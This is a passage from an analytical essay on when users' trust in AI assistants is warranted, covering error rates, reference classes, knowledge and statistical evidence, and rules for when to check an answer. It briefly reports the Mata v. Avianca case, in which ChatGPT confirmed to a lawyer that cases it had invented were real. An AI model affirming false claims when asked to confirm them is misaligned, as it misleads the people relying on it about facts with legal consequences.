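Only the second user's trust is both calibrated and warranted. The first user starts with the right level of trust, but it is unwarranted because it would never change. The third user's trust passes the causal test because it responds to the assistant, but it is always too high.

The causal test has two problems. First, it is too easy to pass if any change to the system counts. Even the user who likes the polished interface would presumably lose her trust if the assistant began to answer in gibberish. The test should use a change that matters to the contract, such as a rise from 4 errors in 100 to 10. Second, the experiment is unfair to people who rely on published tests. A user who relied on a careful test has no new evidence after a secret model swap, so her trust will not change. A fairer experiment would repeat the test and publish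 the result before measuring her trust again.

### Reasoning and track record

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a system's trustworthiness can cause trust. Trust is *intrinsic* when the user understands how the system reasons and that reasoning matches her idea of how it should reach its answers, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. A layperson who doesn't know what good reasoning on the subject looks like may not have this kind of trust even in a simple, transparent model.

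*Extrinsic* trust comes from behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, the system's record in use, or its results on a test set. Lee and See similarly distinguish how automation works from how well it performs, but they add a third basis for trust, the purpose its designers had in mind. Jacovi and colleagues leave trust in the developer out of their model because they regard it as trust between people.

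An error rate is extrinsic evidence, so anyone who trusts the assistant because of it is also trusting the test that produced it. Jacovi and colleagues require that the test data be correct and representative, that conditions have not changed much since the test, and that passing it shows that the system can keep the contract. A test of the assistant could fail any of these requirements. It might cover national rules but not local ones, or the council might change its deadline after the test. The graders might also accept "about a month" as correct when the deadline is 28 days, and a user given that answer could file late and lose her appeal.

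### A figure that the maker would have printed anyway

Suppose the maker's website gives an error rate of 4 in 100, but nobody ever ran a test. The marketing department chose the number because they liked it, and it happens to be true. A user who reads and believes it now expects the right number of errors, and she seems to have evidence for her belief.

Her trust fails the causal test, even in the fairer version that allows time for new evidence to reach her. If the true rate rose to 10 in 100, the website would still show 4 and she would still believe it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, makes a related point about AI agents' explanations of their work. If an explanation is true, there is some condition under which it would have been different. An agent giving a false explanation can also state such a condition, but other people can then test it. The maker could similarly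 publish its test questions and promise a new result after every update, so that outsiders could check.

The user may still be justified in the sense that depends on her evidence, since she had no reason to suspect the maker and companies have some incentive not to publish false figures. The causal test is whether her trust would fall if the assistant got worse, and even an entirely reasonable user can lack that protection.

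### Reliable ways of judging

*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) looks at how the user formed her opinion. A *credence* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, here in the claim that a system is trustworthy rather than in one of its answers. Suppose a company installs many copies of our assistant, and a year later each copy has a 90% chance of still meeting the standard of 4 errors in 100. Then a credence of 0.9 that a given copy is trustworthy is *vindicated*, because it equals the objective probability.

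A lucky guess can also be vindicated. For a credence to be *justified*, Ferrario requires that a reliable process of assessment caused it. A process is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of credences $c$ that are close to the objective probability $r$:

$$|c-r|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the margin of error allowed. Ferrario concedes that $r$ is generally unknown, so researchers would have to estimate it from things like the system's past performance and malfunctions. Users cannot run thousands of tests before relying on a system, but they can use certificates from auditors or other users' assessments.

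Ferrario's account differs from computational reliabilism, which concerns the algorithm's reliability. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe computational reliabilism as accepting that AI is opaque and basing belief in its outputs on indicators such as technical robustness. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* objects that a system's rate of true outputs is a good starting point but not enough, because people who rely on the system must properly assess its trustworthiness. This seems right for our assistant. It is correct 96 times in 100, but that doesn't give a user grounds for trust if she has no evidence of its accuracy.

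Ferrario can disagree with Jacovi and colleagues about the invented figure. If most makers publish honest error rates, believing published rates is a fairly reliable process, and the user may be justified even though this maker invented its figure. But if we define the process as believing this particular maker, it will probably fail as soon as the model changes. Whether the user is justified depends on how broadly we define the process, a problem that Buijsman examines for the outputs of machine learning systems.

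The causal test gives a clearer answer in this case, but the user can't apply it because she can't know what the maker would have printed if the truth had been different. Ferrario's account is more useful to her because she can choose how to judge, for example by believing an error rate only if someone independent of the maker measured it.

### Humility, access and injustice

In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) ask when a particular user has adequate grounds for relying on a particular output, mainly in high-stakes professional work. They assume accuracy and add three conditions.

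*Epistemic humility* means making the limits of the system's competence clear in a way the user can act on, and continuing to do so when she asks for confirmation. One example of its absence is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were.

*Epistemic access* means that users can in practice inspect, question and contest an output. Citations alone don't provide this. Karnatak and colleagues cite an evaluation of legal research tools that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses. Some of these responses cited a real source that did not support the claim, an error that is harder to spot than an invented source.

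*Resistance to epistemic injustice* means not discounting people's knowledge or their need for guidance because of who they are. In the example that motivates IatroBench, a medical benchmark, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same clinical problem got a generic referral.

Karnatak and colleagues hold that all three conditions are necessary, so doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. As support, they describe, for each condition, a system that meets the other two but has a distinct defect. These examples show that the three defects are different, but not that each one always makes reliance unwarranted.

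An assistant that is right 96 times in 100 but states every answer with complete confidence fails the humility condition. But a user who has read a sound, independent test of it on parking questions knows its limits, and if the fine for a mistake is small, it seems reasonable for her to rely on it. Karnatak and colleagues could reply that she still has no grounds specific to this answer. That would matter if the stakes were high, but they set their thresholds by context and say that their framework is less applicable to low-stakes uses.

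When an assistant states a council rule without giving a source, a user who can find the rule on the council's website can still check the answer herself.

Injustice is harder to assess because it may affect only some users' grounds for reliance. The patient has poor grounds for relying on the referral because it omits information they need, but the psychiatrist's fuller answer may be sound. In other cases, injustice undermines everyone's grounds for reliance. Karnatak and colleagues discuss an audit in which résumé-ranking models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of racial comparisons between otherwise identical résumés. No recruiter should treat such a ranking as neutral evidence of who is best qualified.

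The framework is therefore more convincing as a list of what users often need than as a set of strict requirements on the assistant. Humility and access matter most when users have no other way to learn an assistant's limits or check its answers. Karnatak and colleagues use the term *misinformed deference* for cases where people pay careful attention to signs of reliability that are misleading. An example is the user who believed the invented error rate.

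### Who supplies the evidence

Users themselves can rarely produce good evidence about an assistant. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that trustworthiness comes partly from the institutions around a source. Human experts are more credible because peer review and penalties for dishonesty give them reasons to be careful. These institutions also help outsiders tell which experts to believe.

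For AI, they propose that developers and experts agree on standards of competence in each field, and that systems meet them before widespread deployment. Tests should also measure whether a system stays accurate as facts change. A system should be able to provide an audit trail for its claims, including the conditions that would overturn a conclusion. They also suggest public logs of significant model updates, and ways for people to get errors corrected and obtain redress. A log would help with the secret model swap, since users or auditors could see that the published error rate belonged to an older model.

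Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide what level of factual error is unacceptable when AI systems act autonomously in fields like medicine and law. This would address a weakness in contracts that tolerate errors. Makers who write their own contracts can choose an error rate they already meet and test their assistant on questions it is good at.

These proposals come from researchers at Google, which makes AI systems, and they are not evidence that such institutions would work. Most users would probably never read an update log, but they might not need to if an independent certifier read it and withdrew its approval whenever a new model failed the test. A user who relied on the certificate would then trust the assistant less because it had become worse, as the causal test requires. But she would have to trust the certifier, and Jacovi and colleagues treat which experts to trust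 as a question about trust between people.

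## What an average error rate says about a single answer

Suppose an independent certifier has measured our assistant's error rate at 4 in 100, and the user has good reason to believe the figure. Her trust is then extrinsic, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because it rests on test results. But that rate is an average over a large set of questions, and the user has asked only one.

### The reference class problem

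Imagine that the test had 1,000 questions. Of these, 900 were about common facts, and the assistant got 9 of them wrong (1%). The other 100 were about recent court rulings, and it got 31 of those wrong (31%). The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.31 = 0.04,$$

which describes neither group. A user who assumes a 4% risk for every answer overestimates the risk fourfold for common facts and underestimates it almost eightfold for court rulings.

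The parking question involves law, local rules, deadlines and numbers, and the assistant may have a different error rate on each kind of question. Deciding which rate to apply to a single case is the *reference class problem*. More testing doesn't solve it, because the rates can all be accurate and still differ.

*Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman 2023) discusses a version of this problem for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. One option is to measure reliability over every input a system could receive, but then almost no machine learning system is reliable. Buijsman cites an image classifier that recognised vehicles in their usual positions but got 97% of possible poses wrong, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Yet people seem able to form justified beliefs by using such systems on ordinary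 photographs.

An error rate measured only on normal inputs can still cover too broad a group. A program that classified faces by gender was right about 99% of the time for white men and 65.3% of the time for the group it classified least accurately. Buijsman thinks someone could be justified in believing its results for white men but not for everyone.

Buijsman proposes counting only cases that resemble the actual one in both input and content. For the parking fine, the relevant inputs would be other questions about local appeal deadlines. Cases with similar content would include all those in which the assistant answers "28 days" or something close to it, and all those in which it should have but didn't.

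The range must not be too narrow either. If we keep narrowing it, we end up with this one answer, whose error rate is either 0% or 100%. Buijsman discusses Lyons's example of someone who multiplies numbers by adding them. This gives the right result for 2 × 2, but nobody would call it a reliable way to multiply 2 by 2. So the range needs a minimum size, and we must choose it without looking at which answers were right. Buijsman doesn't say exactly how large it should be, and describes the choice as a balancing act.

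Narrow groups also contain less data. With 40 errors in 1,000 questions, the assistant's long-run error rate is probably between 3% and 5%. With 31 errors in 100 questions about court rulings, its long-run error rate on such questions could easily be anywhere from 22% to 40%. A perfect score on only ten questions about parking appeals would prove little, since an assistant that gets a quarter of such questions wrong has a 6% chance of getting all ten right. The user's best choice is probably the narrowest group that clearly includes her question and that the certifier tested thoroughly.

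She should not choose the group by how hard the question feels to her. *Humanity's First Exam* compared 18 AI models with human volunteers on 19 kinds of elementary task and found a negative correlation (−0.64) between human and model accuracy. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models often miscounted objects, a task people found easy. The people and the models answered partly different questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable.

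### Changes in the questions and the model

The same assistant can have different error rates for different users. If half of a trainee solicitor's questions are about recent court rulings, she will get wrong answers 16% of the time. Someone who asks about recent rulings only 2% of the time will get wrong answers 1.6% of the time.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a model's success rate on a random sample of cases is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on future cases, but only if those come from the same distribution. Developers must also keep the test data separate from the data they use to choose the model, or the estimate will tend to be too high.

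The distribution can change even if the user's habits don't. Grote and colleagues mention that many early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value when the virus mutated. According to Buijsman, programs that had accurately predicted demand for products began to fail when the pandemic started and shoppers suddenly wanted hand gel and face masks. If the council cut its deadline from 28 days to 14, an assistant that had always answered correctly would start giving a wrong answer without having changed.

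An error rate also depends on the model's version and settings. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 failed 14.3% of the time on a single try, and its successor, Fable 5.2, failed 6.6%. Gemini 4 Carbon failed 4.4% of the time when set to reason at length and 9.1% on a low setting. The average can also stay the same while the errors fall on a different mix of questions. If a new version of our assistant got every common fact right and 40 of the 100 court rulings wrong, its error rate would still be 4%.

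### Being right once and being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* has 136 families of four closely related tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model attempted each task six times. The paper uses the results to estimate how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each task in a family four times.

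The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of families. Small differences between models grew under this stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

Gemini 4 Carbon's error rate of 4.4% is close to our assistant's. If each of its answers had an independent 4.4% chance of being wrong, it would get 16 in a row right only 49% of the time. It actually did so for 80.5% of families, so its errors must have been concentrated on particular tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra is a more extreme case. It got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of the tasks and all four right on 97.5%, so nearly all its errors were on tasks it got wrong every time.

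GPT-6.2 Astra gets most questions right every time and a few wrong every time, so its 2% error rate is roughly the share of questions it gets wrong, not the chance of error on each question. A user who asks such a model the same question again and gets the same answer has learned very little about whether that answer is right. These error rates don't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had failed.

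### The lottery argument

Even if the user has found the right reference class, and the assistant's answers in it are right 96% of the time, there is an argument that she doesn't *know* she has 28 days to appeal:

1. A belief that rests only on a high chance of being true is not knowledge.
2. The user's belief that she has 28 days rests only on the assistant's known accuracy.
3. Therefore, she does not know that she has 28 days.

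The usual support for the first premise is a lottery example. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, imagine that you hold a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. It seems that you don't know your ticket has lost, even if it has. Now suppose you have a ticket in a smaller lottery and see in the newspaper that other numbers won. Newspapers make mistakes, so you could still have won, and we can set the figures so that the chance of this is also one in a million. Here you do seem to know that your ticket lost.

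In their other main example, a bus injures someone. In one version, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will accept the witness's testimony, but they usually won't find against the company on its market share alone.

The newspaper and the witness are both fallible, so a chance of error alone can't rule out knowledge. Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If your ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers and you would have believed it. But if all you had were the odds, you would still think you had lost. Similarly, if the bus had been red, the witness would probably not have called it blue, but the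 Blue Bus Company would still own 70% of the buses. Enoch and colleagues claim only that a sensitive belief is better, other things being equal, without insisting that knowledge requires sensitivity.

This explanation supports the first premise but casts doubt on the second. The user believes she has 28 days because the assistant gave that answer, and the assistant's accuracy is her reason for believing it, just as a newspaper's accuracy is a reason for believing what it prints. Whether her belief is sensitive depends on how the assistant arrived at "28 days".

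Suppose 96 in 100 councils in the north of the country allow 28 days, and an assistant there tells everybody "28 days". In the south, half the councils allow 28 days and half allow 14. The assistant there reads the council's website but confuses the two figures 4 times in 100. An answer of "28 days" has a 96% chance of being right in both regions. But if a user's council allowed only 14 days, the northern assistant would still say 28, while the southern one would very probably say 14. So the northern assistant is like the market share, and the southern one is like the eyewitness. The second premise is close to the truth in the north and false in the south.

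A language model answering from memory reproduces statistical patterns in its training text, but that text may itself depend on the facts, so the model need not always work like the northern assistant. If the council had always allowed 14 days, most web pages about its fines would have given that figure, and the model would probably have learned it. If the council had switched to 14 days last month, the old pages would have outnumbered the new ones, and the model would still give 28. Its answers can therefore be sensitive to long-standing facts but not to recent ones, which is one possible explanation for a high error rate on recent court rulings.

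Some philosophers prefer a condition called *safety*. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. In Timothy Williamson's formulation, which Buijsman quotes, there is no close case in which the person believes it falsely. Suppose that decades ago Parliament set the deadline at 28 days, and nobody has ever thought of changing it. Then even an assistant that tells everybody "28 days" gives its users a safe belief, though not a sensitive one.

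The southern user's belief is sensitive, but on Williamson's strict formulation it is probably not safe, because an assistant that misreads pages at random could easily have misread hers. Her belief might also be safe if the assistant's errors were like GPT-6.2 Astra's and it got this question right every time. She can't tell from the error rate which situation she is in.

The difference also shows in how we would react to a wrong answer. Enoch and colleagues, drawing on Martin Smith, observe that when market-share evidence misleads us, we can say "you win some, you lose some," but when an eyewitness is wrong, we expect an explanation, such as poor light. If the southern assistant got the deadline wrong, it would make sense to ask which page it had misread. In the north, the only explanation for a wrong answer would be that this council was one of the four.

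### When people say that someone knows

The lottery argument depends partly on what seems to be knowledge, and psychologists have tested whether non-philosophers agree. In one experiment by Turri and Friedman (2013), in *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries*, 143 people read one of three stories about Ellen, who correctly concludes that her lottery ticket has lost. The three versions gave her different evidence:

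| Ellen's evidence | Said that she knows | Said that there was a chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| The odds of winning, 1 in 10 million | 20% | 88% |
| A news report, with a 1-in-10-million chance that the newscaster is wrong | 66% | 90% |
| A news report, with no odds mentioned | 80% | 39% |

About nine in ten people accepted that there was a chance of error in both stories that mentioned odds, but far more of them said Ellen knew when she had watched the news. So the mere possibility of error doesn't explain why people deny knowledge in lottery cases. A lack of justification doesn't explain it either. In another experiment, 91% of participants said that a woman only *believed* a ticket was a loser, although 80% thought her belief was justified.

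Like our user, Ellen in the middle row relies on a source with a known error rate, and most people thought that she knew. But an error rate of 4 in 100 is 400,000 times higher than the newscaster's, and these results don't show what people would say about a rate that high.

Friedman and Turri's *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?* found the same pattern outside lotteries. In one story, Mary sees a dancing bear in the street and wonders whether it is a person in a costume. When she looked carefully and correctly concluded that it was a real bear, 74% of participants said that she knew. When she considered the odds instead, 42% did. Friedman and Turri note that looking again may simply have given her more information.

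They suggest that people distrust conclusions about an individual drawn from facts about a population. In support, they report that people were more willing to say that someone knew something when the probabilistic evidence was specific to the case. In the lottery paper, the same two researchers offer a different explanation, that people who deny that someone knows are partly repeating a stock phrase about lotteries. Either way, the experiments are evidence about how people use the word "know", and people could be using it inconsistently.

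### Whether acting requires knowledge

Even if the user doesn't know that she has 28 days, it may still be reasonable for her to act on the answer. Enoch and colleagues point out that you can reasonably avoid the sandwiches at a deli with a questionable record, even if that record is only statistical evidence about today's sandwich. You can also reasonably bet that a lottery ticket has lost without knowing that it has.

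Enoch and colleagues make the point more forcefully about courts. They compare two criminal justice systems under which your children might live. One convicts only when its courts have knowledge, or sensitive evidence, of guilt. The other doesn't require this but convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second system because it is more accurate, and they call the opposite choice a kind of "epistemological fetishism". They still think courts should be wary of statistical evidence, but because of its effect on incentives. A company that will lose in court because of its market share has less reason to make its drivers careful.

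Some philosophers hold that you should treat something as a reason for action only if you know it. They can point out that it would be foolish to sell a lottery ticket for a penny before the draw on the grounds that it will lose. But the odds already explain why selling would be foolish. If the prize is £5 million and the chance of winning is one in a million, the ticket is worth £5 on average.

The same reply works for the parking fine. The user may not know that she has 28 days, but she can know that the answer is 96% likely to be right and plan accordingly. For planning, whether 96% is the right figure for her question matters more than the difference between the northern and southern assistants. Sensitivity matters indirectly, because an assistant that tells everybody "28 days" will be wrong far more often if she moves to a region where half the councils allow 14.

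### Many claims at once

Now suppose the assistant writes her a guide to contesting the fine. It contains 50 factual claims, each with a 98% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole guide is correct is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

She could reasonably believe each claim and also reasonably believe that at least one is false. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after authors who stand by every sentence of a book but apologise in the preface for the mistakes that must remain. For the whole guide to have a 95% chance of being correct, each claim would need a 99.9% chance of being true.

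If the errors are correlated, the result can be very different. In every row of the table below, each claim is 98% likely to be true and a guide contains one false claim on average.

| How the errors are distributed | Chance that all 50 claims are true | Average number of false claims in a guide that has any |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one in every guide | 0 | 1 |
| Independently | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| 1 guide in 20 relies on an outdated source, which makes 40% of its claims false | 0.95 | 20 |
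| The claims are all true or all false together | 0.98 | 50 |

So the accuracy of individual claims places almost no limit on how likely the whole guide is to be correct. When errors cluster, more guides are free of errors, but the bad ones are much worse. A user who finds one false claim has no reason to doubt the others if errors are independent, but has reason to throw the guide away if errors come from outdated sources.

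Different models' errors can be correlated too. In one family of spatial tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same task, and those 15 failures made up most of the failures in the family. Agreement between two assistants is therefore weaker evidence for an answer than agreement between two independent sources.

### Warrant for a single recommendation

An average can't settle how far to trust one answer, so another approach is to test the answer itself. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, do this for questions without a readily verifiable answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. They use "warrant" in a special sense, to mean the range of situations in which a recommendation is supported. A recommendation may have no warrant. It has *conditional* warrant if it holds for the question asked but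 not for every more specific version, *basic* warrant if it holds for every reasonable specific version but not for some broader or related question, and *strong* warrant if it holds for all of these.

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so they estimate it by asking the model more questions. Their tests have four tiers, and a recommendation's category depends on the first tier at which the model changes its mind:

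| Tier | What the researchers ask | Category if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The same question, ten more times | None |
| T1 | The same choice in other words, for example with the options swapped or "better" changed to "worse" | None |
| T2 | Narrower questions, such as one about engineering students | Conditional |
| T3 | Broader or related questions, such as one about high-school students | Basic |

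A recommendation that never changes gets strong warrant. Vardi and Sedoc call the result a *reliance certificate*. They tried the method with seven models on 100 everyday and professional questions. The number of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25 for the most capable OpenAI model they tested to 81 for a small Llama model.

The researchers had no correct answers to compare with the certificates, so they looked for indirect evidence that the method works. They or outside experts assigned each of 40 further questions to a category in advance. Higher categories generally received higher certificates, and the trend was statistically significant for five of the six models tested. The certificate matched the intended category exactly for 30% to 60% of the questions, depending on the model, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

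About 21 people chose between the options in each of the original 100 questions. They agreed with each other more on questions where the model's recommendation had a stronger certificate, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 for six of the seven models. But agreement is an imperfect stand-in for truth. People split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train is more energy efficient per person, although this question has a factual answer.

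The certificates also contained information that the models' stated confidence did not. Two models stated 100% confidence in their advice on whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but changed that advice when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. Another model stated only 45% confidence in its choice between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn, but never changed that choice.

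The main objection to the method is that a stable answer can be wrong every time. Vardi and Sedoc accept this and note that a "stubborn" model could have strong warrant for every recommendation, and that asking more questions of the same kind would not reveal the problem. They suggest checking beforehand whether a model gets uniformly high certificates on very different questions. Their results are somewhat reassuring. On questions where experts had identified a better option, the models chose it whenever their recommendation had any warrant. But there were only 30 such questions, and they were written to represent particular categories of warrant.

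*Humanity's First Exam* suggests that the tiers differ in how well they would catch errors. Repeating a question, as in T0, would have exposed almost none of GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes. Varying the question looks more promising, because when one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a family of four task variants, it usually did so on only one of them. But the variants sometimes had different correct answers, so a user could not have found the error just by checking whether the answer changed.

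That difference matters for the parking fine because the correct deadline varies from place to place. The northern assistant, which says "28 days" to everybody, would pass all four tiers and get strong warrant. The southern assistant would correctly change its answer when someone asked about a neighbouring council with a 14-day limit, and so would get only basic warrant. To tell the two apart, the user would have to ask about a council whose deadline she already knows is 14 days.

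## When to act on an answer without checking it

Suppose the user estimates a 4% chance that "28 days" is wrong. She can act on the answer now or spend two minutes looking up the rule first. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong deadline would cause her and how good her check is.

### The checking rule

Let $e$ be the chance that the answer is wrong, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer, $c$ the cost of a check, and $d$ the chance that the check catches an error. If the user accepts the answer, she loses $L$ with probability $e$, so accepting costs $eL$ on average. If she checks, she always pays $c$, and she still loses $L$ if the answer is wrong and her check misses it. That has probability $e(1-d)$, so she should check when

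$$c + e(1-d)L < eL, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad edL > c.$$

The quantity $edL$ is the average loss that a check prevents.

Suppose her time is worth \$45 an hour, so a two-minute check costs her \$1.50, and suppose the check would catch nine errors in ten, though the real rate would have to be measured. With \$50 at stake, checking prevents an average loss of 0.04 × 0.9 × \$50 = \$1.80, more than it costs, so she should look the rule up. With \$20 at stake, it prevents an average loss of only \$0.72, so she should accept the answer. Checking is worth the cost when more than about \$42 is at stake.

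The loss $L$ is an average over the ways the answer could be wrong. If she believes the limit is 28 days and it is actually 14, she may lose her appeal, but if it is actually 35, the mistake does her no harm.

In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) derives a similar rule for readers deciding which research papers to read closely. They can trust, verify or ignore each paper, and they verify only those by authors of middling reputation, because checking papers by the best authors prevents too little damage and checking papers by the worst turns up too few correct results. Kuhle first assumes that verification is perfect, then, in a footnote, allows it to miss some errors. Under the second assumption, comparing verification with trust gives exactly the rule above.

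The rule applies whether or not the user *knows* that she has 28 days. Woodard argues in *Why Double-Check?* that people can rationally double-check what they already know, for instance to become certain of it. Other philosophers hold that we may inquire only into what we don't know. If a user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and \$10,000 at stake, a two-minute check would save her \$9 on average, so she should make it. Woodard's opponents could reply that with so much at stake she doesn't know the answer, but they would then agree that she should check.

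### Where the rule needs adjusting

The rule assumes that correcting a caught error costs nothing, because the user finds the right date on the council's page. In the model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker who detects an error has to redo the task. If redoing it costs $r$, each catch saves only $L-r$, and checking is worthwhile when $ed(L-r) > c$. With \$50 at stake and \$10 of extra work, a check would save \$1.44 on average, which no longer exceeds the cost of checking.

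The rule also assumes that a check never rejects a right answer. Right answers are so common that even rare false alarms matter. A check that rejected 2% of right answers would throw out about 2 of them for every 3.6 errors it caught.

Huang and colleagues focus on workers whose employers bear some of the cost of mistakes. For example, an advice worker might look up deadlines in her own time, and a missed deadline might cost her \$50 and her client another \$50. If the assistant's error rate falls from 4% to 3%, a check saves her only \$1.35, less than the \$1.50 it costs her, so she stops checking. Her own average cost falls from \$1.70 to \$1.50, but her clients now get 3 wrong deadlines in 100 instead of 0.4. Huang and colleagues show that a better AI can make some workers less valuable to an institution in this way, even if they are perfectly rational, and that a tiny change in the AI's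 ability can make a worker stop checking.

The user may also have a safe alternative, such as appealing today, which works whatever the deadline is. If rearranging her day to do this would cost \$10, she should accept the answer when less than \$42 is at stake and check it when the stakes are between \$42 and \$2,125. Above that she should appeal today, because the small chance that her check misses an error puts too much money at risk. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns AI agents acting on stored information, also finds that demand for checking can rise with the stakes and then collapse.

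If someone is going to appeal today anyway, looking up the deadline is a waste of time, because no result would change what they do. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested whether language models skip such useless checks when they work with imperfect partners. Not testing the partner was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios, but the Sonnet model bought a test in 29 of those 32 and the Gemini model in 26. In 17 scenarios, neither available test would have lowered later costs, so even a free test would not have helped.

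### The value of a signal

Now suppose the assistant marks 80% of its answers "sure", of which 1% are wrong, and 20% "unsure", of which 16% are wrong. The overall error rate is still 4%. Real assistants may not give such a signal, but with this one the user can apply the rule to each group separately. With \$50 at stake, a check saves an average of \$0.45 on a "sure" answer and \$7.20 on an "unsure" one, so she should check only the "unsure" answers. The table gives the average cost per answer for different stakes.

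| Loss from a wrong answer | Accept everything | Check everything | Check only "unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$10 | \$0.40 | \$1.54 | \$0.41 |
| \$20 | \$0.80 | \$1.58 | \$0.52 |
| \$50 | \$2.00 | \$1.70 | \$0.86 |
| \$200 | \$8.00 | \$2.30 | \$2.54 |

At \$50, the signal cuts her cost by about half compared with checking everything. It is worth most at around \$42, where she would otherwise be indifferent between accepting and checking. At \$10 and \$200 it is worth nothing, because she should treat both groups the same way. However, if she checks only "unsure" answers, about 1.1 wrong answers in 100 get past her, compared with 0.4 if she checks everything.

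If 4% of the answers in each group were wrong, the labels would save her nothing. With \$50 at stake, a check would be worth \$1.80 in either group, so she should still check everything. That would cost her \$1.70 per answer, compared with \$1.94 if she checked only the "unsure" answers.

A good signal of which answers are more likely to be wrong can be worth more than a lower error rate. With \$50 at stake, an assistant that gets 6 answers in 100 wrong, with errors in 1% of its "sure" answers and 26% of its "unsure" ones, costs the user \$0.96 per answer. An assistant that gets only 4 in 100 wrong but gives no useful signal costs \$1.70 per answer.

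Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried to build this advantage into AI systems. They assumed that a person accepts confident recommendations and does the task herself when the system is unsure, and they trained classifiers to maximise her expected payoff instead of their own accuracy. On one artificial dataset, the new classifier was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than the standard one, but the average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654 (where accepting a correct recommendation is worth 1). On all four real datasets, which covered lending, reoffending and hospital deaths, the payoffs achieved fell. The principle is sound, but this experiment gives little evidence that the training method works on real data.

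Signals can also be graded, with more than two levels. According to *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), the best policy for these signals has two thresholds. You accept answers that score above the upper one, reject those below the lower one, and thoroughly check those in between.

### When the user has information of her own

The $e$ in the rule should reflect everything the user knows, including things the assistant doesn't. She might vaguely remember a letter that mentioned 14 days. If such a memory is ten times as likely when "28 days" is wrong as when it is right, the chance that the answer is wrong rises from 4% to 29%. She should then check the answer even if only \$20 is at stake.

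A person can find it surprisingly hard to combine her own information with an assistant's confidence, even if that confidence is perfectly calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, consider people whose decisions are *monotone*. If such a person would act at some level of her own confidence and the AI's, she would also act if either were higher. They prove that in some cases every monotone policy is worse than the best policy, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative.

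The smallest example in their proof has six equally common situations, shown here with invented percentages. The user wants to know whether an appeal would succeed, and appealing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 50%. The table gives the true chance for each combination of her hunch and the assistant's estimate.

| Her own hunch | Assistant: 40% | Assistant: 50% | Assistant: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
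| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The assistant is calibrated, since the success rates in each column average out to its estimate. Her hunches are informative too, with average success rates of 20%, 50% and 60%. But when the assistant's estimate is 50%, she should appeal if her hunch is medium and not if it is high. With the best policy, she makes the right decision 80% of the time. With a monotone policy, she is right at most 70% of the time, because if she appeals on a medium hunch when the estimate is 50%, she must also appeal on a high one. If she ignored her hunches and followed the assistant's estimate, she would be right 60% of the time.

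Calibration allows this because it averages over people's hunches. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the AI's confidence separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, an assistant that took into account that her hunch was high would give 80%, 20% and 80% in the three cases, and she could safely act on the higher figures. She needs a property they call *human-alignment*, which means that the chance of success never falls when her confidence and the AI's each rise or stay the same. If it holds exactly, some monotone policy is optimal.

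It is less clear whether misalignment matters much in practice. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined 15,063 predictions from four tasks, including recognising sarcasm and identifying a city from a photograph. People with AI help outperformed the AI alone only on the city task, where alignment was best. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

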